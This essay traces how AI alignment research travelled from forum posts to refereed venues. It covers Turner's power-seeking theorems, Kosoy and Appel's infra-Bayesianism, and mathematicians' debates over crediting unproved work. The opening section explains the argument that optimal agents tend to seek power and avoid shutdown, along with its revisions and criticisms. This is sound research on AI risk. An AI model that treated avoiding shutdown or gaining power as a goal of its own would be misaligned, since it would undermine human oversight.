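Any distribution of rewards over states has different versions, made by shuffling which states get which rewards. "Most" in the inequality means that at least as many of these versions favour \(B\) as favour \(A\). The proof pairs each version that favours \(A\) with a different version that favours \(B\), made by exchanging the labels. If \(B\) also contains a useful pattern that is not in the copy, the reverse inequality fails.

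Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid any one particular final state, such as shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the arXiv version, uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on one final screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns.

An action that gives the agent more power is not always optimal for more reward functions. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the agent can reach any of three final states by going north, but only two of them by going northeast. When rewards are uniformly distributed, going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

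A forum reader pointed out that the result also depends on how the modeller describes the states. Suppose each state includes a log of every button the agent has pressed, and that after eating candy the agent can still press one of two buttons that do nothing. Eating candy now leads to two final states, as waiting does. The probability that waiting is optimal therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although nothing that matters in the game has changed. Turner's conclusion about shutdown therefore holds only if the model treats shutdown as a single state.

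### From the first post to the published paper

The first post, in December 2019, claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power, partly because Turner had misinterpreted one of the results. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory, and Rohin Shah, a co-author of the NeurIPS paper, noticed the error. Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation. A second post sketched proofs for rewards that were not independent and identically distributed, but Turner later removed the sketches because he thought the actual theorems would look different.

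Over the next year Turner spent several hundred hours extending the results and rewriting the paper. He then rewrote the main post for the LessWrong Review of 2019's posts. The new version gave conditions under which power-seeking is more likely to be optimal and a counterexample to the original claim.

NeurIPS referees had already reviewed the paper by then. Turner reported in the comments that two of their reviews were extremely positive and one was very negative. He said the negative reviewer had identified real shortcomings, which Turner had since fixed. That submission evidently failed, because he also said he expected the paper to do well "this year" at NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS accepted it in 2021, about two years after the first post, and chose it for a spotlight talk.

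| Version | What it claims | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, December 2019 | Optimal policies tend to seek power | Unclear to readers; the general claim was false |
| Rewritten post, winter 2020–21 | Power-seeking is more likely to be optimal in certain environments | Optimal policies; independent, identically distributed rewards |
| NeurIPS 2021 | The same holds for most ways of shuffling any reward function | Optimal policies; suitable symmetries in the environment |
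| NeurIPS 2022 | Many other ways of making decisions have the same tendency | Changing a parameter can redirect the decision |

Turner did not list the shortcomings that the negative referee found, so it is hard to know which improvements came from refereeing. He announced in July 2021 that the theorems no longer needed independent, identically distributed rewards, but he may have made that change on his own initiative. An early version of the paper presented a theorem as showing that farsighted optimal agents would usually acquire resources, but in the later version this is only a conjecture. The paper thanks its anonymous reviewers and 29 named people, including Kosoy, Adam Shimi and Steven Byrnes.

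John Wentworth wrote the most searching public review for the LessWrong Review. Wentworth thought the definition of power was basically right but objected to using an unstructured Markov decision process, which treats the state of the whole world as a single object with no parts. This makes it hard to express that two agents compete for the same resource, or that an agent cares about one part of the world and not another. Wentworth preferred a network of variables in which only a few nearby variables affect anything far away, and agents with different long-term goals compete to control them.

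Turner accepted the criticism. He wrote that he always hoped for reviews like this of his academic papers, but that reviewers rarely understood the work so clearly. The published paper still kept the unstructured models. Following Wentworth's advice would have meant developing a different theory.

Formal proofs also made the work too hard for some readers to follow. One commenter, Ofer, understood the informal argument very well but could not follow the paper after spending hours on it, and therefore worried about using it to persuade outsiders. Turner did not plan to send the argument to sceptics such as LeCun until it had passed peer review.

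### The sequel

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to agents that are not optimal and cannot see the whole state. The new theorems depend on whether changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect the agent's choice.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a deliberately crude example of a procedure that takes a number \(\theta\) from 1 to 6 and chooses \(A\) if \(\theta = 1\) and \(B\) otherwise. The procedure does not optimise anything, but it chooses \(B\) for five of the six settings, and changing \(\theta\) from 1 to any other number changes the choice from \(A\) to \(B\). The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses \(A\), because it cannot be redirected. When \(B\) is a larger set of outcomes, such as everything a Pac-Man player can still do while alive, a procedure that can be redirected in the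 right way will choose from \(B\) for most settings of its parameter.

After publication, a forum reader showed that "most" comparisons of this kind can go round in a circle. Suppose three options score as follows under three settings of a parameter:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second option | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third option | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The first option beats the second under two settings, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. The theorems remain true, since the paper claims only a limited form of transitivity, but this cycle makes it harder to treat "most settings favour \(B\)" as a ranking. The reader suggested a stricter definition that avoids the problem, and was told that about another hour's work would make the suggestion a good Alignment Forum post.

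### What the papers did for Turner's career

Turner (2022) included both sets of results in a doctoral dissertation, which he put on arXiv that June. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he lists two NeurIPS spotlights among his achievements, one of them for earlier work on preventing side effects, and says that he used to be bad at writing academic papers. He then took a postdoctoral position at CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, and by November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He mentors new alignment researchers in the MATS programme, whose biography page, *Alex Turner*, says that he "formulated and proved the power-seeking theorems".

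The papers probably helped, but the record does not show how much. Turner had been an intern at CHAI in 2018, and CHAI helped to fund the first paper, so its researchers already knew him. He also had other publications, and neither job was a tenure-track post. Refereeing most clearly helped his doctorate, since he could base the dissertation partly on papers that a leading conference had accepted.

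A commenter on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* had often referred DeepMind researchers to the first paper, and said that a formal NeurIPS paper worked much better with them than Omohundro's original essay. Turner, however, thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier, and admitted that he had stayed with comfortable, well-defined problems because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". The commenter disagreed, arguing that others might build on the theory to design systems without incentives to seek power.

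### Whether the theorems apply to trained systems

In May 2023 Turner added a notice to the top of the forum post saying he now considered the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions.

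The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, the training procedure uses reward to make some of a network's actions more likely and others less likely. Suppose engineers train a network on the candy game and give chocolate the highest reward, but the network finds the candy first and keeps getting a small reward for it. It may learn to eat candy every time, even though the optimal policy is to wait. The share of trained networks that would wait can therefore differ from the share of reward functions for which waiting is optimal.

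Another forum member had raised a related objection with Turner, arguing that we can learn little about real agents from optimal policies. A human who was optimal for reproductive success might be born knowing an enormous amount, the critic argued, but that does not help predict what real people do. Turner replied that researchers should understand the simple case first and then add realistic complications. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

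He judged the sequel less harshly, and thought it had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. But he delayed announcing it on the forum, partly because he feared it would reinforce mistaken ideas about AI systems as utility maximisers. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper so that it would stop misleading people.

Philosophers have raised separate doubts. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that they would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their current desires, but thinks these tendencies give only weak support to the philosopher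 Nick Bostrom's prediction that superintelligent AI would cause a catastrophe by default. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea may have limited predictive value, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants.

All of these criticisms could hold even if the proofs are correct. The NeurIPS referees reviewed the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do, which is a contribution to reinforcement learning whether or not it predicts how future AI systems will behave. Their acceptance is evidence that the theorems are correct and interesting, although NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read the appendices that contain the proofs. It is much weaker evidence that trained networks resemble optimal policies, which is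 a question for experiments and theories of training. The paper warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A hiring committee is unlikely to see Turner's later verdict. It appears in a notice at the top of the forum post, but the committee would follow his CV to the NeurIPS proceedings, where the abstract has no such notice.

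## Infra-Bayesianism, from a forum sequence to learning-theory papers

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and act in a world too complex for it to describe. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began posting it on a forum in August 2020. The refereed conference COLT published their paper on one part of it almost five years later, in the summer of 2025. Turner's power-seeking theorems took about two years to get from the first forum post to a refereed conference.

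### Choosing by the worst case

A Bayesian agent has one probability for each event. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions, and it judges each action by its lowest expected payoff across the set. Suppose the agent believes only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 on heads then has a lowest expected payoff of 0.3, so the agent prefers a sure payment of 0.4. A Bayesian who thought every value in that range equally likely would put the chance of heads at 0.5 and take the bet.

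In symbols, if \(\Psi\) is the set of distributions, the agent picks the action \(a\) with the largest value of

\[
\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\text{payoff of } a].
\]

Unlike ordinary expectations, these values are not additive. A bet on tails is also worth 0.3 to this agent, but the two bets together are worth 1, because they pay exactly 1 however the coin lands.

Economists and statisticians had long studied such sets under the name "imprecise probability". In the 2021 podcast interview with Filan, Kosoy said she had only vaguely heard of the idea when she started. She and Appel added a connection to reinforcement learning.

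### Worlds that no hypothesis fits

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Theorems guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions come to match what happens if the problem is realizable, but otherwise they may never match. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and at first considers every bias equally likely. After \(n\) flips with \(s\) heads, this learner assigns a probability of \((s+1)/(n+2)\) to heads on the next flip.

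If the flips alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. But suppose they come in runs of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, five of them heads, the learner predicts heads with probability 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. At the end of that run it gives tails a probability of 11/17, and sixteen heads follow. It makes the same mistake at the start of every later run.

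The physical world is bound to cause this kind of trouble, because an agent is a small part of it and cannot hold an exact model of the whole. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else open. If the world is a stream of bits, one such hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. It contains every probability distribution with that property, including those in which the other bits follow no computable rule. If the property holds, the agent can learn it and benefit from it.

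Opponents who predict the agent are a special case. In another of Gelb's examples, a predictor called Omega will ask one of two yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. A player who bets wins $1.10 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one, so the bet looks slightly favourable. But Omega knows how the player will guess and asks a question the player will get wrong if there is one. The player is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so the average result is \(\tfrac14\times\$1.10-\tfrac34\times\$1=-\$0.475\). A Bayesian who assumes that the guesses don't affect the correct answer keeps betting. The infra-Bayesian's set includes distributions in which Omega chooses questions this way, so betting has a negative expected value in the worst case and the agent declines.

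### Twenty-four posts, fifteen of them proofs

Appel, who posts as Diffractor, meant to write one short summary of Kosoy's scattered earlier posts. The mathematics did not work out, Kosoy found a more general theory, and the project took five months. Appel and Kosoy write in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and turned sketches into full proofs.

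LessWrong's index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists 24 posts, 15 of which are proof sections. The first eight, three main posts and five proof sections, appeared on 26 and 27 August 2020. By the site's estimates, these main posts take 82 minutes to read and these proof sections take 153. The introduction received 62 comments, but none of the five proof sections received any. The forum has no record of anyone checking the proofs, though some readers may have done so elsewhere, since the authors planned a group reading on a chat server and thanked Alex Mennen for feedback on drafts.

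Much of the length came from Appel and Kosoy's requirement that an agent, after updating on new evidence, do what it would have planned to do beforehand. An example in the introduction shows that updating every distribution in the set separately does not achieve this. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments, and it has no probability for which. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

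If the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is clearly right. The table gives the average earnings of the two remaining plans.

| What the agent plans to say if it sees heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". If the coin lands heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that forgets what it would have earned on tails then sees a worst case of 0 for both answers, and no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it must remember how much the other branch contributed in each environment. Appel and Kosoy therefore attached an extra number to each distribution and built a theory of the resulting objects, which they called sa-measures.

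They also wanted the theory to handle predictors such as the one in Newcomb's problem, and for this they used the "Nirvana trick". The agent considers one environment in which the predictor expected it to take one box and another in which the predictor expected it to take both. By assumption, it receives an infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong. Taking one box then yields $1 million in the first environment and infinity in the second, so the worst case is $1 million. Taking both yields infinity in the first and $1,000 in the second, so the worst case is $1,000. The agent chooses the option with the better worst case, so it takes one box. According to the introduction, the trick needs repairs before it works in general. One author later recalled it as a "weird hack that happens to work", which a more elegant version of the mathematics produced automatically.

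### What it cost to make the sequence readable

According to the introduction, following the posts required "loading a tower of novel concepts" into one's head. One reviewer for the LessWrong Review called the introduction a favourite among the year's agent foundations work, adding, "I say this without actually understanding it". Votes in the Review don't record whether the voter understood the post.

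In March 2022 Abram Demski's *Job Offering* advertised for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. Demski thought the theory very promising but had talked to several people who "bounced off" the posts, and suspected that nearly everyone did. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts but still could not apply the ideas with confidence. Demski wanted someone who could fully understand the mathematics (mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis) and had good judgement about exposition.

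A mathematician in the comments had also tried and failed to get into the theory, and pointed out that it was hard to tell whether it was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Another commenter guessed that a few tasks of 100 hours each might cost $50,000 to $100,000. Demski's search led to a hire, but nobody has published what the work cost.

In the same discussion, a reader concluded that the sequence looked designed to secure intellectual priority for original research. One of the theory's authors explained that the correct update rule, expressed differently, was already in a 1993 paper by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, and that the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. A referee from economics might have asked for the first version to cite the 1993 paper.

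Other people also tried to explain the theory. Adam Shimi, who had proposed a journal for the field, published a 24-minute guide in January 2021. LessWrong's index also lists a beginners' video series, a 12,000-word rewrite, a "very non-technical" explanation and a $500 contest, run by John Wentworth, to restate the theory in the language of game theory. The video series scored 140 points, compared with 111 for the introduction it was meant to make accessible. nLab, a wiki for mathematicians and physicists, has a brief entry, *infra-Bayesianism*, that presents the theory as a generalisation of imprecise probability.

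Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their sequence to newcomers. They have added a notice describing its notation as obsolete, and they direct readers to Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. MIRI commissioned the series, and Gelb finished it at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy leads research. Gelb mostly uses plain sets of distributions and leaves the more general objects until the last part, which came out in December 2025, more than five years after the original sequence.

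### Bandits and regret

To reach learning theorists, Kosoy had to prove the kind of result they publish, which is often a regret bound. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, without knowing in advance which arm pays best. Its regret after \(N\) rounds is

\[
N\times(\text{average reward of the best arm})\;-\;(\text{expected total reward the agent collects}).
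\]

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this number. If regret grows more slowly than \(N\), the loss per round shrinks towards zero, which means the agent learns.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) starts from a standard method that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms the agent has rarely tried. With \(K\) arms and rewards between −1 and 1, this method's regret over \(N\) rounds is at most \(8\sqrt{KN\ln N}+3K\). For ten arms, the average regret per round is therefore at most about 0.094 over a million rounds and about 0.011 over 100 million. No method can guarantee much better, because every policy has regret of at least \(\tfrac1{10}\sqrt{KN}\) on some bandit.

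This result assumes that each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy assumes only that each arm has a fixed set of distributions, from which an adversary may choose a different one in every round. The agent doesn't know the sets but knows a class of hypotheses about them. Regret then compares the agent's rewards with the highest worst-case average reward of any arm. Kosoy gives an algorithm for hypothesis classes with a suitable linear structure, proves an upper bound on its regret, and shows that some features of the bound are unavoidable.

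The work was her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and is more than 160 pages long. Kosoy had already mentioned bounds of this kind in the comments on Demski's advertisement, so writing up the full proofs and examples evidently took much longer than finding the first results.

On 10 May 2024 Kosoy announced the thesis on LessWrong as "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits". Readers can learn little about such work from its karma. On her profile, the announcement has 40 points, while a question she asked eight days earlier about which skincare products are supported by evidence has 120.

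### The paper at COLT

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend a theory that Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han had published at COLT two years earlier. Foster and his co-authors measure how hard a learning problem is with a number called the decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the agent has an estimate \(\overline M\) of how actions lead to outcomes, and chooses actions at random with probabilities \(p\). The coefficient is

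\[
\min_{p}\ \max_{M\text{ close to }\overline M}\Big(\text{best average reward under }M\;-\;\text{average reward of }p\text{ under }M\Big).
\]

A model \(M\) is "close" to the estimate \(\overline M\) if the squared distance between the outcomes they predict, averaged over the actions \(p\) selects, is at most \(\varepsilon^2\). The agent's actions will soon produce evidence that distinguishes the estimate from a model far from it, but not from a close one, so the agent must also get nearly the maximum possible reward under any close model.

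Appel and Kosoy replace each model's single distribution with a convex set, which they call a "robust" model, so they have to redefine the coefficient. Distance becomes one-sided, so an estimate that a coin lands heads half the time is at distance zero from a model that allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.7. They also calculate the agent's reward under the estimate instead of the model's worst case, since the worst case need not occur. Finally, they replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

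With this "fuzzy" coefficient, they prove that over \(T\) rounds their algorithm satisfies

\[
\text{regret}\;\le\;2T\,\text{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.
\]

Here \(\beta\) limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's estimates, \(\alpha\) limits how much they overstate rewards, and \(\delta\) is the permitted probability that either limit fails.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from logical induction. Each model has a bettor who profits steadily if the model is true and the market's odds are far from it. Another bettor profits whenever the market is too optimistic about rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. This limits how much any bettor can win, so neither kind of error can continue indefinitely. With 1,000 models and a 1% chance of failure,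 for example, the total inaccuracy stays below \(\ln 200{,}000\approx 12.2\), however many rounds there are.

In a robust problem the agent's benchmark may look low. If the alternative to betting on heads with the earlier coin is a sure 0.4, the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 400, even if the coin really lands heads 70% of the time. But that coin also fits a narrower model, in which the chance of heads is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the benchmark is 600. An algorithm with low regret against both benchmarks has to earn close to 600, so it does not stay cautious once it has learned that conditions are better than the worst case.

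The paper's upper and lower bounds do not match as closely as those of Foster and his co-authors. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to \(\sqrt\varepsilon\), for instance, regret grows at most roughly as \(T^{3/4}\), ignoring estimation errors, while the lower bound is only \(T^{1/2}\). The bounds still settle which problems an agent can learn at a power-law rate, provided that it can make accurate estimates. The paper also improves on earlier results in two special cases. In the setting of Kosoy's thesis, the bound now grows in proportion to the hypothesis class's dimension rather than to its square. In one form of reinforcement learning, regret now grows as \(T^{1/2}\) rather than \(T^{2/3}\). The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knew whether an efficient one could achieve the \(T^{1/2}\) rate.

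The proceedings version of Appel and Kosoy's paper is 83 pages long. COLT's reviewers judge a paper mostly on its main text, which takes up about a dozen of those pages.

### What changed between the forum and the proceedings

| | Forum introduction, 2020 | COLT paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the approach | Infra-Bayesianism | Robust online decision making |
| Whoever picks the worst case | "Murphy" | "Nature" |
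| Basic object | Sets of sa-measures | Convex sets of probability distributions |
| Examples | Coin games, Newcomb-like problems | A household robot, a self-driving car, an investment portfolio |
| Reason for interest | Artificial general intelligence and alignment | Standard assumptions in reinforcement learning are unrealistic |
| Main promise | Consistent updating and a decision theory | Upper and lower bounds on regret |

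Both the introduction and the paper give the central argument that the world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so no usable hypothesis can describe it exactly. Appel and Kosoy compare their approach with existing work on adversarial bandits and robust reinforcement learning, and explain what each of those approaches assumes that theirs does not. A learning theorist can therefore judge the paper without having read the forum posts.

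They left out the extra number attached to each distribution, the updating rule that needed it and the Nirvana trick. Some of these omissions reflected a change of mind about the research. By the time of Demski's advertisement, one of the authors already thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice than a good updating rule, and that narrower objects might suit learning better. The regret bounds were new mathematics, so calling the move to COLT a translation understates the work.

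COLT's approval covers only the paper, not the forum posts that contain the treatment of Newcomb's problem and most of the theory of sa-measures. Kosoy described that treatment to Filan as the first completely formal account of why an agent should take one box. Forum readers can easily connect the paper to the posts because its authors announced it on LessWrong as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". Someone who finds it in the COLT proceedings will see neither that name nor any mention of alignment in the title or abstract.

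In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running thread of brief notes, Kosoy advises authors to write for people who skim. "Time is expensive, words are cheap", she argues, so conclusions should come first and the statement of a theorem should not depend on terms defined deep in the text. The COLT paper follows the first part of this advice better than the original sequence did, with its results in the main text and the long proofs at the back. The second part is harder to apply, and the paper's theorem on linear bandits contains two quantities, \(R\) and "sine", that the main text describes only roughly.

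### What the authors gained

Kosoy's forum writing led to paid research before she had an academic position. She told Petillo in an interview that she had earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked in the software industry for years, mostly on computer vision. She began posting on LessWrong in her free time and was invited to workshops, and MIRI eventually offered to pay her. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her work on alignment full time. According to Filan, she had written three papers by March 2021.

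After her master's thesis, Kosoy became a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa. In June 2025 her forum profile also listed positions at CORAL and at ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, and she wrote on the profile that "my PhD research and my CORAL/ALTER research are one and the same". She entered the university without having to give up the programme she had developed on the forum, and a COLT paper from it can count towards an academic career in a way that the forum posts cannot. No public record shows how much weight the Technion gave to the posts, the thesis or anything else when it admitted her.

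She does not depend on a university for money either. The COLT paper acknowledges support from MIRI, the British research agency ARIA and two other funders, and ALTER (2026) reports that separate grants will support her work at CORAL until about the end of 2027.

Appel has less of a public academic record and published much of the work under a pseudonym, so a committee would need someone to explain that Diffractor, who wrote most of the sequence, is the Alexander Appel of the COLT paper. The proceedings list Appel first, but that may only reflect alphabetical order, which theorists often use. The forum introduction explains who contributed what better than the refereed paper does, because it credits Kosoy with most of the ideas and Appel with working out the proofs.

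## How mathematicians have credited unproved and informally published work

Long before the Alignment Forum opened, mathematicians were arguing about how much credit an author deserved for a conjecture, a sketched proof or a result worked out in public, and they did not always follow their own rules. A mathematics department brings these habits to its evaluation of an alignment theorist.

### Jaffe and Quinn's complaint

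In the early 1990s, theoretical physicists such as Edward Witten were making claims about knots and higher-dimensional shapes without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to do the same. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, welcomed this speculation but thought that crediting it carelessly did harm. They called speculative work "theoretical" mathematics, by analogy with theoretical physics, and argued that proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in physics.

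Jaffe and Quinn's main complaint starts from mathematicians' custom of not giving credit twice for the same result. Suppose a famous mathematician announces a theorem but publishes only an outline of the proof. Anyone who then works out the missing steps is seen as just filling in details of somebody else's theorem. If the famous mathematician had called it a conjecture, the same work would count as proving a well-known conjecture, which can make a career. People therefore avoid the problem, leaving what Jaffe and Quinn called a "dead area", where the gaps stay open and nobody knows which parts are safe to build on.

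Jaffe and Quinn took one of their examples from Jaffe's own work. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result about quantum field theory that Jaffe and two colleagues had been trying to prove. The three did not return to the problem until two years later, when no Russian proof had appeared, and they eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos published a retraction. Another example was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, which describes the possible geometry of a large class of three-dimensional shapes. According to Jaffe and Quinn, Thurston had never fully published the proof, and the claim had become a roadblock for many researchers.

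They proposed these rules:

- An author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title should contain a word such as "speculative", so that the warning appears in every citation.
- Whoever supplies the rigorous proof should get a major share of the credit for the final result.
- Journals should publish announcements only as summaries of full papers that a journal has already accepted.

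An Alignment Forum post can comply with all of this. ARC called its no-coincidence conjecture a conjecture, so anyone who proves it can expect most of the credit. Jaffe and Quinn did not object to people circulating announcements informally to establish priority. But they wanted mathematicians to keep refereed publication distinct from "a posting on a bulletin board", and expected the distinction to become hard to maintain as journals went online.

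### Who deserves the credit for an idea

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published the article, invited replies. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah agreed that authors should separate proofs from heuristic arguments, but objected to the rule on credit. He thought André Weil deserved considerable credit for the whole conception of the Weil conjectures in algebraic geometry, even though Grothendieck and Deligne eventually proved them. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of the main theorem about harmonic forms was faulty, and better analysts had to replace it. Mathematicians still honoured Hodge because they thought his insight mattered more than the technical failure.

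Nate Soares made much the same argument for MIRI's papers when he valued Garrabrant's insight above the proofs. Atiyah's examples only partly support him, because mathematicians had decades to find out how useful Weil's and Hodge's ideas were. A tenure committee may have to judge a definition that is three years old.

Albert Schwarz, who worked on quantum field theory, thought that a single label for unproved work was too crude. In 1987 he had conjectured that a certain knot invariant could be derived from quantum field theory, and a year later Witten gave a heuristic proof that went much further. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rules, both results would count as conjectures. Schwarz suggested flags running from A, for a complete rigorous proof, to F, for a heuristic argument that the author's methods could not make rigorous. Flag B meant that the author had detailed proofs but had left them out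 of the paper, and flag E meant that the author believed the gaps could be filled without essentially new ideas. The flags are narrower than the forum's epistemic-status notes, because they describe only the state of the proof.

Schwarz also refused to set anyone's share of the credit in advance. He wrote that in some areas of quantum field theory a rigorous proof is often a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, while in other cases a careful student could supply the proof.

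Other replies were less sympathetic to speculation. Saunders Mac Lane wrote, "It is not mathematics until it is finally proved." Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, worried that a respectable label for unproved work would let good mathematicians publish without trying their hardest to find a proof, even though they were the people most likely to find one. A forum has the same problem if an author can win recognition for a conjecture and then stop trying to prove it.

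### Thurston's reply

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way of doing that. He thought the profession's emphasis on "theorem-credits" slowed progress, and compared it to judging footballers only by the goals they score.

Thurston supported this with two episodes from his own career. The first began when he was a young man working on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to follow without a background few readers had, and newcomers saw little credit left for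 themselves.

When he moved on to three-dimensional shapes, he deliberately changed his approach. He mailed lecture notes to about 1,200 people, gave many talks and concentrated on explaining how he thought. He was slower to publish his proofs, which left other people room to find and publish their own, and the field grew.

These episodes don't fit Jaffe and Quinn's diagnosis well, because published proofs helped drive researchers out of one field, while an incompletely documented theorem helped draw them into another. Thurston agrees with Jaffe and Quinn that researchers avoid problems that offer them no credit, but adds that they also need an accessible way to learn the subject. The infra-Bayesianism sequence had proofs from the start, but it put readers off much as Thurston's papers on foliations had, and it later needed other people to explain it.

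Mathematicians accepted the geometrization theorem before its full proof was in print. Experts spent a long time discussing it with Thurston, and others relied on those experts and on his record. At a 1980 workshop, he found that some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists but an hour to explain to analysts, and that other parts were the reverse. These discussions were a form of checking, probably better than a hurried referee's report, but they were possible only because many good mathematicians wanted to spend time with him. He admitted that he had not felt a strong need to compete for more credit, and a candidate for tenure could hardly say the same. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget that he was defending his own work.

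Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that most mathematicians cannot learn a proof in conversation with its discoverer, and that people far from the main centres and later generations have only the literature. Thurston had cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, as one that experts believed before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993, and that "the written documents really are primary". Wiles published a proof in 1995.

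Jaffe later became president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, where he devised the Millennium Prizes of $1 million each for seven famous problems, as Harvard Magazine's *Stubborn Theorems* (2001) reports. The institute awarded the first prize for a proof whose author had never sent it to a journal.

### Perelman's proof and the people who checked it

The Poincaré conjecture, which Henri Poincaré formulated in 1904, is that a closed three-dimensional shape can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. On the surface of a doughnut, by contrast, a loop can get caught around the hole.

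Richard Hamilton had developed a method of attack called Ricci flow, which gradually evens out a shape's curvature, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius \(r_0\) stays round and shrinks, so that after time \(t\)

\[
r(t)^2 = r_0^2 - 4t ,
\]

and it vanishes at \(t = r_0^2/4\). A less regular shape may develop a thin neck that pinches off before the rest has become round. The remedy is to cut out the neck, cap the ends and restart the flow. For this to work, a mathematician has to know what the shape looks like near every place where the flow breaks down. The cuts must also not come faster and faster, after half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, because the flow could then never get past the first second. Grigori Perelman solved both problems. If all the pieces eventually shrink away, it is possible to work out what the original shape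 was, and the condition on loops leaves only the sphere.

Perelman posted three preprints on arXiv, in November 2002, March 2003 and July 2003, and lectured on them at four American universities. In them he proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture, which includes the Poincaré conjecture as a special case. He claimed less than he might have, writing in the first preprint that he was carrying out "some details of Hamilton program". According to Communications of the ACM, he never submitted the proof to a refereed journal.

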